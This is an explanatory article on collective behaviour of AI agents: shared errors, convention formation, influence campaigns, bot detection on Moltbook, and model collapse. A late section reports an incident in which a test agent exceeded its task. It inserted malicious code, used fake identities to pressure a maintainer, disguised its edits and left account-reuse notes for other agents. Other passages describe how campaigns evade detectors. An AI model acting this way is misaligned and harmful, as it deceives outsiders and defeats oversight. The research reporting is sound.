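Small changes to the request can reduce the overlap. When the researchers told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. On Moltbook, the request varies in a similar way with the owner's personality file and the posts the agent has just read. Agents that have default files and read the same feed have much less to set them apart.

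### Shared mistakes

When many accounts make the same mistake, a false claim can look well supported. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a harder test, pairs that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. People would probably exceed these baselines too, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often on their errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

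In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues had each of 20 firms use a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interview the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have got none. This comparison exaggerates the harm, since every firm might reasonably reject a weak application. But the simulation shows how firms can shut out the same people without consulting each other.

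Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent opinions a group of models provides. For *k* models whose errors have an average correlation of φ,

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ).

Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. At that correlation, even 10,000 models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. These disagreements were often about ambiguous sentences, so some of the shared errors are defensible readings. Panels of people were not fully independent either, but they were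 equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 votes.

Models also share failures in mathematics, where right answers are clearer. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), about twice as many as the correlation between pairs of models would predict. A few of the 17 may reflect mistakes in the answer key, which would also make every model appear wrong.

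Some models' errors overlap much less than others'. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that the error patterns of eight models across 62 tasks had an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. A mix of models can therefore contain some independent judgement, but the number of brands in the mix is a poor guide to how much.

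Even a real drop in correlation may not prevent many shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept a false claim:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models of the same family, both accept 9.8%. With 0.26, the average across families, it is still 8.2%.

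Gorbett and colleagues measured a still smaller difference across 15 open models, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairs of models from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

Accuracy affects the number of shared errors more than variety does. If both models in the example accepted only 10% of false claims, and their errors had a correlation of 0.36, they would both accept the same false claim 4.2% of the time. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the correlation would rise as models improve, but even at 0.5 this would happen only 5.5% of the time.

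## Accounts that reach agreement by interacting

Agents can settle on a shared word or habit by interacting in pairs, even if none of them sees the whole group and nobody leads it. Accounts can also act alike because they share instructions and models, but here each agent changes its choice in response to what others do. Experiments have produced such agreement many times, though under conditions that open platforms rarely meet.

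### The naming game

The standard model of this process is the naming game, in which a group has to settle on one name for one thing. In the version for language models, each meeting has four steps:

1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent proposes a name from a fixed list without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Both agents add the two proposals and the result to a record of their last few meetings, which they see before their next choice.

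Agents earn nothing for agreement across the group, only for matching the partner in front of them.

A run with four agents (A to D) and two names (Q and M) shows how this can be enough. Each agent proposes the name that appears most often in its record, which includes its own proposals and its partners'. If the names are tied, it proposes the name its latest partner proposed. The first proposals are random.

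| Meeting | Proposals | Points each | Next proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: Q, B: M | −50 | A: M, B: Q |
| 2 | C: M, D: Q | −50 | C: Q, D: M |
| 3 | A: M, D: M | +100 | A: M, D: M |
| 4 | A: M, B: Q | −50 | A: M, B: M |
| 5 | C: Q, D: M | −50 | C: M, D: M |

In meeting 4, A keeps M because M makes up four of the six entries in its record, while B's record is tied, so B adopts M from A. From then on A and B both propose M, and after meeting 5 so do C and D. If the program had paired B and C in meeting 3, they would have matched on Q, and everyone would have settled on Q by the same steps. Since the two names are equally good, the one the group adopts depends on chance.

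### Agreement among copies of one model

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 agents play this game. The agents used ten letters as the possible names, and each had a record of five meetings. All agents in a group ran on the same model, which was Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

With all four models, the groups came to agree on one letter. This took at most 15 population rounds with three of the models and longer with Llama-2, the oldest. If a round means as many meetings as there are agents, as in the team's later work, 15 rounds are 360 meetings, or 30 turns per agent. Llama-3 groups of up to 200 agents also agreed in a similar number of rounds, and so did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

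The prompt made agreement easier than it would be among strangers. It described a 100-round game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and didn't mention a wider population, so the choices of many different partners looked like those of one partner. This gave a model good reason to predict that the next choice would resemble the last.

### How a group acquires a preference its members lack

If chance alone decided, each name would win about equally often. In a simpler version with only Q and M, the agents' first proposals were close to even, but the final outcomes were not:

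| Model | First proposals of M | Runs that ended on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |
| Llama-2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |

None of the first-round figures differs significantly from 50%. Llama-3 chose Q slightly more often at first, yet its groups always settled on M. The evidence for Claude is weaker, since 40 flips of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

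The bias comes from how agents respond to their records. After one meeting, Llama-3.1 agents almost always kept a name that had matched (99.4%) and took their partner's name after a mismatch (97.3%). This rule alone can't favour either name, because if one agent says Q, the other says M and both switch, the totals stay the same.

By the third meeting, agents were breaking the rule more often, mostly in favour of M. When an agent had failed to match twice in a row, proposing a different name each time, and its latest partner had said M, it proposed M next in 84.8% of cases. If its latest partner had said Q, it should have proposed Q equally often, but it did so in only 45.1% of cases. Averaged over the most likely records, the chance of proposing M was 50.8% in the first meeting, 48.7% in the second and 56.3% in the third. A test of single agents with empty records would therefore have missed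 the preference.

Once one name has a lead, the lead grows. As a simplified model, suppose each agent proposes the majority among three names it has recently heard. If a share *x* of proposals are M, the next share is

*x*′ = *x*³ + 3*x*²(1 − *x*) = 3*x*² − 2*x*³.

The first term is the chance that all three names were M, and the second is the chance that exactly two were. A share of 50% stays at 50%, but a share of 52% grows to 53%, then 54.5%, and exceeds 99% after ten steps.

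This also explains why larger groups are more predictable. With 24 agents choosing independently, chance typically shifts the starting share by about 10 percentage points in either direction, enough to cancel or reverse a 2-point tilt. With 10,000 agents, chance shifts it by only about half a point, so the tilt almost always determines the result.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found the same pattern with language models. Running thousands of models at once would have cost too much, so they recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible record, then used those probabilities to simulate agents. They tested four models and eleven pairs of socially loaded words, such as "her" and "his".

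Large groups that could agree at all always agreed on the same word. The group size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and word pair. Interaction sometimes strengthened an individual preference and sometimes reversed it. Single Llama agents, for example, preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The effect of interaction also depended on the model. Single agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

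*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues from these results that agreement in a very large group of identical agents is less like a choice of convention than a fixed property of the model, though it shows only when the agents interact. One mark of a norm is that the group could have settled on something else, but above the critical size these groups always settle on the same word, even when the other word would also be stable.

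### Overturning an agreement

Ashery and colleagues also tested how many stubborn agents can change an existing convention. They started with a group whose records contained only one name, then added a committed minority, agents that propose the other name at every meeting whatever happens. The table shows the smallest minority that brought over everyone else:

| Model | To replace M with Q | To replace Q with M |
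|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1 | 10 of 24 (42%) | none needed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama-2 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Llama-3.1 groups abandoned Q on their own. Llama-2 needed a "minority" of two-thirds to abandon M.

In the classic mathematical model, a committed minority of about 10% is enough to replace an established name. Agents in this model have no points or record of meetings, only a list of names they know. A speaker says one name from its list. If the listener knows it, both delete all their other names; otherwise, the listener adds it. An agent who knows only the old name therefore knows both after hearing the new one from a committed agent. When committed agents are few, these undecided agents usually hear the old name next and delete the new one. Above about 10%, there are enough undecided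 agents to confirm the new name to one another, and the old one falls out of use. Variants with other assumptions give thresholds of up to 40%, and an experiment with people found about 25%.

The language models' thresholds fall on both sides of the classic figure, so no single percentage describes "AI agents". The individual values are also rough, coming from ten runs per condition, or three for Llama-3, which played with a shorter record and in a larger group. For the other models, the minority had to succeed within 30 population rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

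In all of these groups, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks where each could meet only its neighbours. On the most unequal network, a few hubs had many neighbours, while about half of the agents had four or five. The median committed minority needed on this network was 16% when its members had random positions, 35% when they had the fewest neighbours, and 3% when they occupied the hubs.

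The results behind these medians varied widely. In six of nine word pairs, between 1 and 32 committed agents were enough to make Llama groups abandon their less stable word, but some conventions gave way only when nearly every agent was committed. The hub result is still the most relevant to a forum where a few accounts get most of the attention, because a widely read account that repeats itself and ignores replies behaves much like a committed hub. However, it would have a hub's influence only if its readers had a reason to match it.

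### Other models and mixed groups

In an independent replication, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a similar game with 24 agents and twelve smaller open models. Ten models formed conventions in at least 90% of runs, and two never did. He tested committed minorities of 10 to 40% on nine of the ten. The minority overturned the convention at 20% in two models, at 30% in two and at 40% in three, but failed even at 40% in the other two.

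Bin Tareaf's agents agreed quickly partly because they all saw the ten names in the same order, so identical models tended to pick the same one straight away. When he gave each agent its own random order, seven of eight models still agreed in every run but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long, and the eighth failed in one of three runs. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the names from the start, so this problem doesn't affect their results. Even with shuffled lists, Bin Tareaf's agents agreed at least twice as fast as the classic model predicts, which he attributes to a shared preference for certain names.

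The prompt could also affect whether agents agreed at all. One model formed conventions in 90% of runs when its persona was written as a sentence, and in none when the same persona was laid out as a table. Another went from never agreeing to always agreeing when its persona was made self-interested.

Barrie and Törnberg raised a more basic objection in 2025, that the naming game is well known and the models may be reproducing a published result from their training data. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues accepted that such contamination is an important problem but maintained that it doesn't explain their findings. They had also obtained biased agreement with reworded prompts and with random strings as names. Memory of earlier experiments might explain why agents try to match each other, but it can hardly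 explain why they settle on one random string rather than another.

Real platforms mix models, but none of these experiments did. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) put eight agents from each of three models, for example Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, into one group. They filled each agent's record with its model's own label, a meaningless five-letter string. Agents earned no points, and the prompt contained no instruction to agree, though it described players as repeatedly choosing a label for the same thing. Only the listener in each meeting updated its record.

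In all seven model families, the strongest model's label won most often. When a group had only two models from the same family, the stronger one won 67 to 83% of runs in the four families tested. The labels had no meaning, so the stronger model can't have won by being right. Minegishi and colleagues attribute the result to consistency. If an agent's record contains 12 copies of one label and 8 of another, a larger model is more likely to repeat the majority label, while a smaller one varies more and so spreads its own label less reliably. When they mixed three models of similar size from different families, their shares of wins were 39%, 36% and 25%, close to chance.

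Groups of 24 that mixed models still reached agreement when every agent started with a full record of its own label, but the mix changed which agents determined the outcome. Larger mixed groups haven't been tested. The number of meetings needed to reach agreement grew faster than the group, so an agent in a group of 24 took about twice as many turns as one in a group of three.

### A simulated influence campaign

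Agents in the naming game can do almost nothing except agree. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, studied coordination in a less restricted setting, a simulated platform like Twitter where agents could post, comment, re-share and follow. The researchers instructed ten campaign agents to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 agents played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these users shared the campaign's politics and half opposed its politics.

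The campaign agents worked under one of three regimes. In the first, they knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew which accounts were their teammates. In the third, they knew their teammates and also met every five steps to review how their posts had done and propose tactics. A separate agent then compiled a shared strategy from these proposals. Each regime ran three times, for 50 steps each time.

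| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Comments that went to teammates | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Density of links within the team | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Reciprocity within the team | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Similarity of the team's posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what teammates re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
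| Re-shares by ordinary users, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing one's teammates produces nearly as much coordination as deliberating and voting. This is true of who interacted with whom. Knowing teammates accounted for the whole rise in density (the share of possible links between teammates that existed) and for 15 of the 17 points by which comments to teammates increased. The conclusion is less true of what the team promoted and how far it spread, since knowing teammates accounted for less than half of the total increase in re-share overlap and about 60% of the increase in re-shares by ordinary users.

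The table also shows the effect of a shared goal alone. Only nine of the 49 other accounts were teammates, so random re-sharing would have sent about 18% of re-shares to teammates. Among agents that knew only their goal, the share was 82%. These agents could probably recognise teammates by their posts, since only the team knew the hashtag at the start. Their posts were also nearly as similar to one another as under the other regimes. The similarity among ordinary users' posts was about 0.62.

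No person told these agents to re-share one another's posts or to repeat messages that had done well. One agent said it re-shared a post because the post had "already gained engagement from several teammates". But a person had chosen the candidate, the hashtag and the team.

The smaller differences are uncertain because there were only three runs per regime. The significance tests compare pairs of agents or single comments, which aren't independent when the agents react to one another. The ordinary users were also language models, so their re-shares are poor evidence of how people would respond.

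Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, found that coordinated accounts had little influence on how posts spread during the 2019 British election. In state-backed campaigns from several countries, their estimated influence varied widely, and in some it matched or exceeded that of the same number of accounts at the network's core. The estimates are based on who re-shared whom, so they measure potential reach, not whether anyone changed their mind.

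### From the game to an open platform

The experiments differ from a forum such as Moltbook in several ways that favour agreement, but agreement doesn't require all of them. Agents agreed without points in Minegishi and colleagues' study, and groups of different models agreed too. A fixed list of names isn't necessary either. In the classic model, speakers can invent names, and the group still settles on a single name because listeners add each new one to their lists.

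In all these games, every agent has to choose a name for the same thing whenever it meets another agent, and it sees what its recent partners chose. On Moltbook, an agent doesn't have to agree on anything with the author of a post. It can write about another subject, and it may keep no record of its last visit. Agents there influence one another's writing only weakly, which is to be expected under these conditions and doesn't contradict the laboratory results.

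Agreement is more plausible where agents benefit from making the same choice. The test-taking agents that left notes for one another on small German wikis did benefit, because an answer was useful only if other agents looked on the same page. Agents that exchange files, tag tasks or divide up work have a similar reason to settle on common formats and labels. The experiments suggest that the outcome in such settings would depend on which models the agents run on and which accounts the others see most, and that tests of single agents would predict it poorly.

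## Telling undirected coordination from human operation

Observers can rarely tell from posts alone whether a person is running a group of accounts. The same burst of comments can come from a planned campaign, one person's script, or unconnected agents reading the same feed. Better evidence comes from actions that scheduled agents could hardly take and from records of who controls the accounts.

### Three causes of the same burst

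Suppose forty accounts praise a new cryptocurrency token within ten minutes. This could be a campaign, in which someone told forty agents to promote the token and each agent wrote its own comment. It could be a bot farm, in which one person's script posts from forty accounts in turn. Or it could be undirected coordination, in which many accounts behave in similar or mutually reinforcing ways without any person or agent having planned it. For example, agents with similar models and the same instruction files may have reacted in similar ways to a post about the token at the top of the feed.

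A burst of comments can arise without direction or an unlikely coincidence. Even if each of 10,000 agents visits only once every four hours, there are about 417 visits in any ten minutes, so forty comments would need only one visitor in ten to respond.

The three causes leave different traces over a longer period. Campaign agents keep mentioning the token on other days and under other posts. Accounts in a bot farm tend to start and stop together and can post far faster than any heartbeat allows. Unconnected agents move on to whatever tops the feed next.

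### Timing as evidence of a person

Li tried to identify human involvement on Moltbook from the heartbeat, the timer that wakes an agent. An agent that runs by itself should post at fairly even intervals, while a person prompts an agent at odd moments. The measure is the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between an account's posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / mean gap.

The standard deviation measures how far the gaps typically are from their mean. Gaps of 4, 4 and 4 hours give a CoV of 0. Gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 11.7 hours also average 4 hours, but their standard deviation is 5.4 hours, so the CoV is about 1.4. Li classifies accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1 as human-influenced, and those in between as unclear.

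The results changed considerably between the first version of the paper and the revised version five days later:

| Version | Data up to | Accounts classified | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | 5 February | 7,807 with at least three posts | 26.5% | 36.7% | 36.8% |
| 12 February | 10 February | 9,838 with at least five posts | 15.3% | 29.9% | 54.8% |

The agents probably didn't change that much in five days. According to Li, the longer period lowered the autonomous share by 4.7 percentage points, but new accounts raised it by 4.6. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from new rules about which accounts and timestamps to count. The revised version still leaves out the 82% of authors who posted fewer than five times.

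An agent can also post irregularly without any human help, because it doesn't have to post at every check. Suppose it wakes on a perfect schedule and posts at a random fraction *p* of its checks. The average gap is then 1/*p* checks, with a standard deviation of √(1 − *p*)/*p*, so

CoV = √(1 − *p*).

An agent that posts at half of its checks has a CoV of 0.71, and one that posts at a tenth has a CoV of 0.95. An agent's CoV falls below 0.5 only if it posts at more than three-quarters of its checks. One would therefore expect many agents running alone to have a CoV between 0.5 and 1.

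Outages and schedule changes can push an agent's CoV above 1. An agent that posted every four hours for two weeks, apart from one 48-hour gap during Moltbook's shutdown, would have a CoV of 1.11. With only ten gaps, including the long one, its CoV would be 1.57. When visits changed from four-hourly to half-hourly on 5 February, an agent with ten four-hour gaps followed by a hundred half-hour gaps would have a CoV of 1.23. Li reports removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing the shutdown or adjusting for the new schedule. Some of the 54.8% may therefore be agents that nobody was prompting.

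### The shutdown as a test

Li's main evidence that timing reveals human involvement comes from the 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart on 3 February, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of all accounts. Li concludes that agents under close human control returned first because their owners noticed the restart sooner.

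The shutdown itself could have produced much of this difference. An account that posted both before and after it has a gap of at least 44 hours in its record, which raises its CoV regardless of who was running it. Accounts that never came back have no such gap, so early returners would look more irregular than average even if timing had nothing to do with people. The 36.9% also comes from the first version's classification. The revised figure for all accounts is 54.8%, which narrows the contrast.

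In a second result from the same paper, Li classified accounts using only their posts from 3 to 6 February, and 47.9% counted as autonomous, up from 9.2% in the days around the shutdown. Li attributes the increase to scheduled agents resuming before people did, which contradicts the claim that human-operated agents returned first. Both results make more sense if the long gap affected the classification, because a period that begins with the restart doesn't include it.

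Other evidence doesn't settle the matter. In the first version, accounts with very irregular timing more often belonged to owners with no followers on X (28.5%, against 18.3% for very regular accounts), and their posts contained more signs of promotion. In the revised version, neither ownership nor content was significantly related to timing, although the content check was cruder. Li acknowledges having no accounts known to be autonomous or human-prompted to test the method on. Researchers could test it by running their own agents on Moltbook, prompting some by hand and leaving the others alone.

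Regular timing doesn't prove that an agent is acting independently either. If a marketer told an agent to post an advertisement every four hours and never intervened again, the CoV would be close to 0 even though the message came from the marketer.

### Four accounts on one day

The case for human operation is much stronger for the four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, 32% of those Li collected up to 5 February. Of the 118,455 with a readable date, 99.8% were posted on 5 February. The busiest account wrote 46,074 comments, or about one every two seconds if they were all posted that day. An agent waking every half hour would have had to write 960 comments per visit, and Moltbook's rules allowed 100 a day. Someone was almost certainly running a script that ignored the checklist.

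It is less certain that one person ran all four accounts. On the 877 posts where two of the accounts commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li considers this a sign of a single operator, but separate programs that watch for new posts could also comment within seconds of each other. The comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which Li notes is evidence against a single operator. Common control is still the most likely explanation because all four accounts started and stopped on the same day.

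The 32% can also mislead because it covers only the comments collected. Moltbook's posts had received 3.86 million comments in total by 10 February, and the four accounts' comments amount to 3.4% of those.

### Where the viral stories started

Li also looked for the origins of six stories that made Moltbook famous. For each, Li found the earliest post containing certain keywords, checked its author's timing, and compared how common the subject was before and after the shutdown.

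| Subject | First author's CoV | Fall in share of posts after shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | above 1 | 2.5-fold | probably human |
| The crustacean religion | above 1 | 2.9-fold | probably human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | above 1 | 2.5-fold | probably human |
| Hostility to humanity | 0.88 | 7.2-fold | probably human |
| Talk of "my human" | unknown | 3.9-fold | suggested by Moltbook's files |
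| A secret language | unknown | 1.6-fold | mixed |

The paper emphasises that none of these stories began with a clearly autonomous account. But only four of the accounts that posted first had enough posts to classify. Of all classified accounts, 15.3% counted as autonomous, so four chosen at random would include no autonomous one about half the time (0.847⁴ = 51%). The earliest post with a keyword may also not be the one that others copied. For example, the supposed origin of the consciousness story was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI.

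The declines after the shutdown are also hard to interpret. Li argues that subjects faded because they had depended on people, who now had to reconnect their agents. However, the revised data include 9 February, when token claims began to flood the site, which would lower every other subject's share of posts. Between the two versions, the measured decline for "my human" grew from 2.5-fold to 3.9-fold, and the secret language, which had shown no decline, now showed one of 1.6-fold. Both changed by a factor of about 1.6, as they would if the only change were more unrelated posts. The decline in hostile posts grew from 3.1-fold to 7.2-fold, which the extra posts don't fully explain.

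Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found more direct evidence. Li reports that Stewart traced several of the most viral screenshots to people's marketing accounts or to posts that had never existed on Moltbook. People very probably started some of the famous stories, but tracing individual posts is better evidence for this than timing is.

The "my human" posts came from a suggestion in Moltbook's skill file that agents "share something you helped your human with today". Thousands of agents could follow that suggestion without prompting from their owners, but a person or a program had written it.

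### When many agents reach the same post

Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *MoltGraph*, looked for coordination in what accounts did together, using 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments from 28 January to 26 February. They define an episode of coordination as at least five different agents commenting on or upvoting the same item within ten minutes. They found 5,479 episodes on posts, involving about nine agents and lasting four minutes on average.

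Coordinated posts received 506% more engagement in their first five days than other posts from the same community and time. Their exposure, estimated from feed snapshots taken roughly twice a day, was 243% higher. When accounts linked to Moltbook's operator were excluded, the increases were 365% and 105%.

Mukherjee and colleagues say that these figures don't show that coordination caused the attention. An appealing post can attract a quick burst and many later comments without the burst causing the later comments. The burst also counts toward the engagement it is supposed to explain. The average post in the data has 1.8 comments, so a burst by nine agents would put a post at about five times the average even if nobody else responded. The researchers tried six definitions, and the headline increases are the highest they found. The other five definitions gave increases of 352 to 487% in engagement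 and 102 to 185% in exposure.

Agents acting without human direction can also easily meet the definition. With 417 visits every ten minutes, only 1.2% of visitors need to react to the same post to produce five responses in that time.

Repeated contact between the same accounts is more informative, provided it exceeds what chance would produce. Two very active agents, cybercentry and Subtext, made 2,760 and 2,369 posts and comments and met on 211 posts. If each agent had sent every post and comment to a different, randomly chosen thread, they would have met on about 114. The rest could easily have come from both agents reading the same busy feed. The agents moltalphahk and ahmiao were less active, so chance would produce at most 26 meetings, but they met on 131 posts, all in the "general" community. They replied to each other 137 and 123 times. Something connected these two, but it could have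 been a shared operator or a checklist that made each agent answer every reply.

Reliable ownership records could help decide between such explanations. Mukherjee and colleagues found 2,328 agents linked to the X account of Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, including those behind all ten of the most discussed sets of posts. No other X account had more than four agents. The researchers suggest that Schlicht created many agents for maintenance and testing, which would mean that a person closely tied to the platform owned many of its most popular accounts. The site may instead have filled in his account by default when an owner was missing, in which case the real owners can't be identified from the record.

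### Campaigns designed to look independent

Someone who wants to hide a campaign can avoid the obvious signs. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that

- keep lasting identities and memories,
- pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content,
- adapt to people's reactions as they happen,
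- need little human oversight, and
- can work across several platforms.

Most of Moltbook is not a swarm by this definition. Its agents generally have no shared goal, respond little to votes and may keep no memory of earlier visits. The four accounts that flooded the site with comments are closer to a traditional bot farm.

The article, which appeared in *Science* six days before Moltbook opened, is a forecast and an argument for policy, and doesn't document a swarm with all five properties. In its main historical example, Russia's Twitter campaign around the 2016 American election, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that agents could overcome the cost and slowness of such human-run campaigns, for instance by testing many versions of a message and spreading the best ones. They say the harm to democracy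 depends on how platforms, advertisers and governments respond.

They also expect the boundary between command and undirected behaviour to blur. A person might set a goal and send occasional updates while thousands of agents work out the details locally. Investigators would find few individual orders, even though the campaign served one person's purpose.

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor continuously for unusual coordination, under public audit, and to judge whether accounts are authentic and independent instead of whether their claims are true. This avoids making a platform the arbiter of truth, but it can flag legitimate movements, because supporters of a real cause also post in bursts. An attacker could train agents to imitate those supporters.

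Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested how well detectors find varied campaigns by inserting model-written ones into 1.07 million real messages from 195 Telegram channels, so they knew which messages belonged to a campaign. Detectors that look for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed once a campaign reworded its messages, spread them out over time or dropped its links. A detector that compared meanings across languages found loud campaigns but missed quiet ones. It also raised false alarms more often on channels with some political perspectives than others.

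All the detectors failed when the researchers inserted the campaigns into a simulation where language models also wrote the ordinary messages. Those messages were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real ones, so a campaign no longer stood out. A forum of agents might have the same problem, because similar wording is weaker evidence of a campaign among agents that already write alike than among people, who normally write differently. Moltbook's posts are probably more varied than the simulation's messages, since its agents differ in their models, owners and subjects.

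### A campaign nobody ordered

An agent can also plan a deceptive campaign by itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced models, saw this happen in July 2026 while giving agents a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

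To the maintainer, this could have looked just like a person running several accounts. People had set the goal of solving the challenge, but nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The agent planned the campaign itself, so this wasn't undirected coordination either. Neither the timing nor the wording of the accounts' posts could have shown whether a person or the agent had planned the deception.

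The conditions made such behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits, though agents sometimes overstepped even with the correct instructions.

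According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did in one of 35. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages on GitHub inviting others to collaborate on the challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts, much as the test-taking agents on the German wikis worked from one another's notes. An outsider could have mistaken several agents acting in turn for a single account holder.

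AISI could establish all this because it had records of what each agent did, which neither the maintainer nor a researcher studying public posts would have. Even those records don't fully show what the agent intended. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets weren't real people. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Logs can show that an agent planned a campaign without a human order, but the agent's written reasons are poor evidence of why it did so.

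## Why training on model output loses rare content

If each generation of models trains only on the previous generation's output, rare words and facts disappear first, even if every model learns as well as possible.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish an early and a late stage of this process, which they call model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses the tails of the original distribution, meaning the many things that each occur rarely. In late collapse, its output has little variety left and barely resembles the original data. They name three sources of error:

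- Finite samples: a corpus of limited size leaves out some rare things by chance.
- Limited model families: a model may be unable to represent the true pattern, however much data it gets.
- Imperfect training: the training procedure may not find the best version of the model.

### How a word disappears for good

Finite samples are enough to cause collapse. Suppose a model learns by counting how often each word occurs, then writes 1,000 words by drawing at random with those frequencies. A word with probability 0.001 should appear once on average, but the chance that it doesn't appear at all is

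(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If the word is missing from the sample, the next model gives it a probability of zero and never writes it. No later model can recover the word, because each one trains only on its predecessor's output. If the word appears twice instead, its probability doubles. Its average frequency across many runs therefore stays at 0.001, even though it disappears permanently from some of them.

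Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how quickly this happens. If a word occurs λ times in a large original corpus, the chance that it has vanished by generation *k* is approximately

exp(−λ × *g*ₖ), where *g*₁ = 1 and *g*ₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−*g*ₖ).

This gives the following chances:

| Occurrences in original corpus | Gone after 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
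|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 14% |

The number of generations it takes models to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original corpus. Suresh and colleagues conclude that fairly common words may take very many generations to forget. A larger corpus helps because each word occurs more often, but even a huge corpus contains many names and facts that occur only once or twice.

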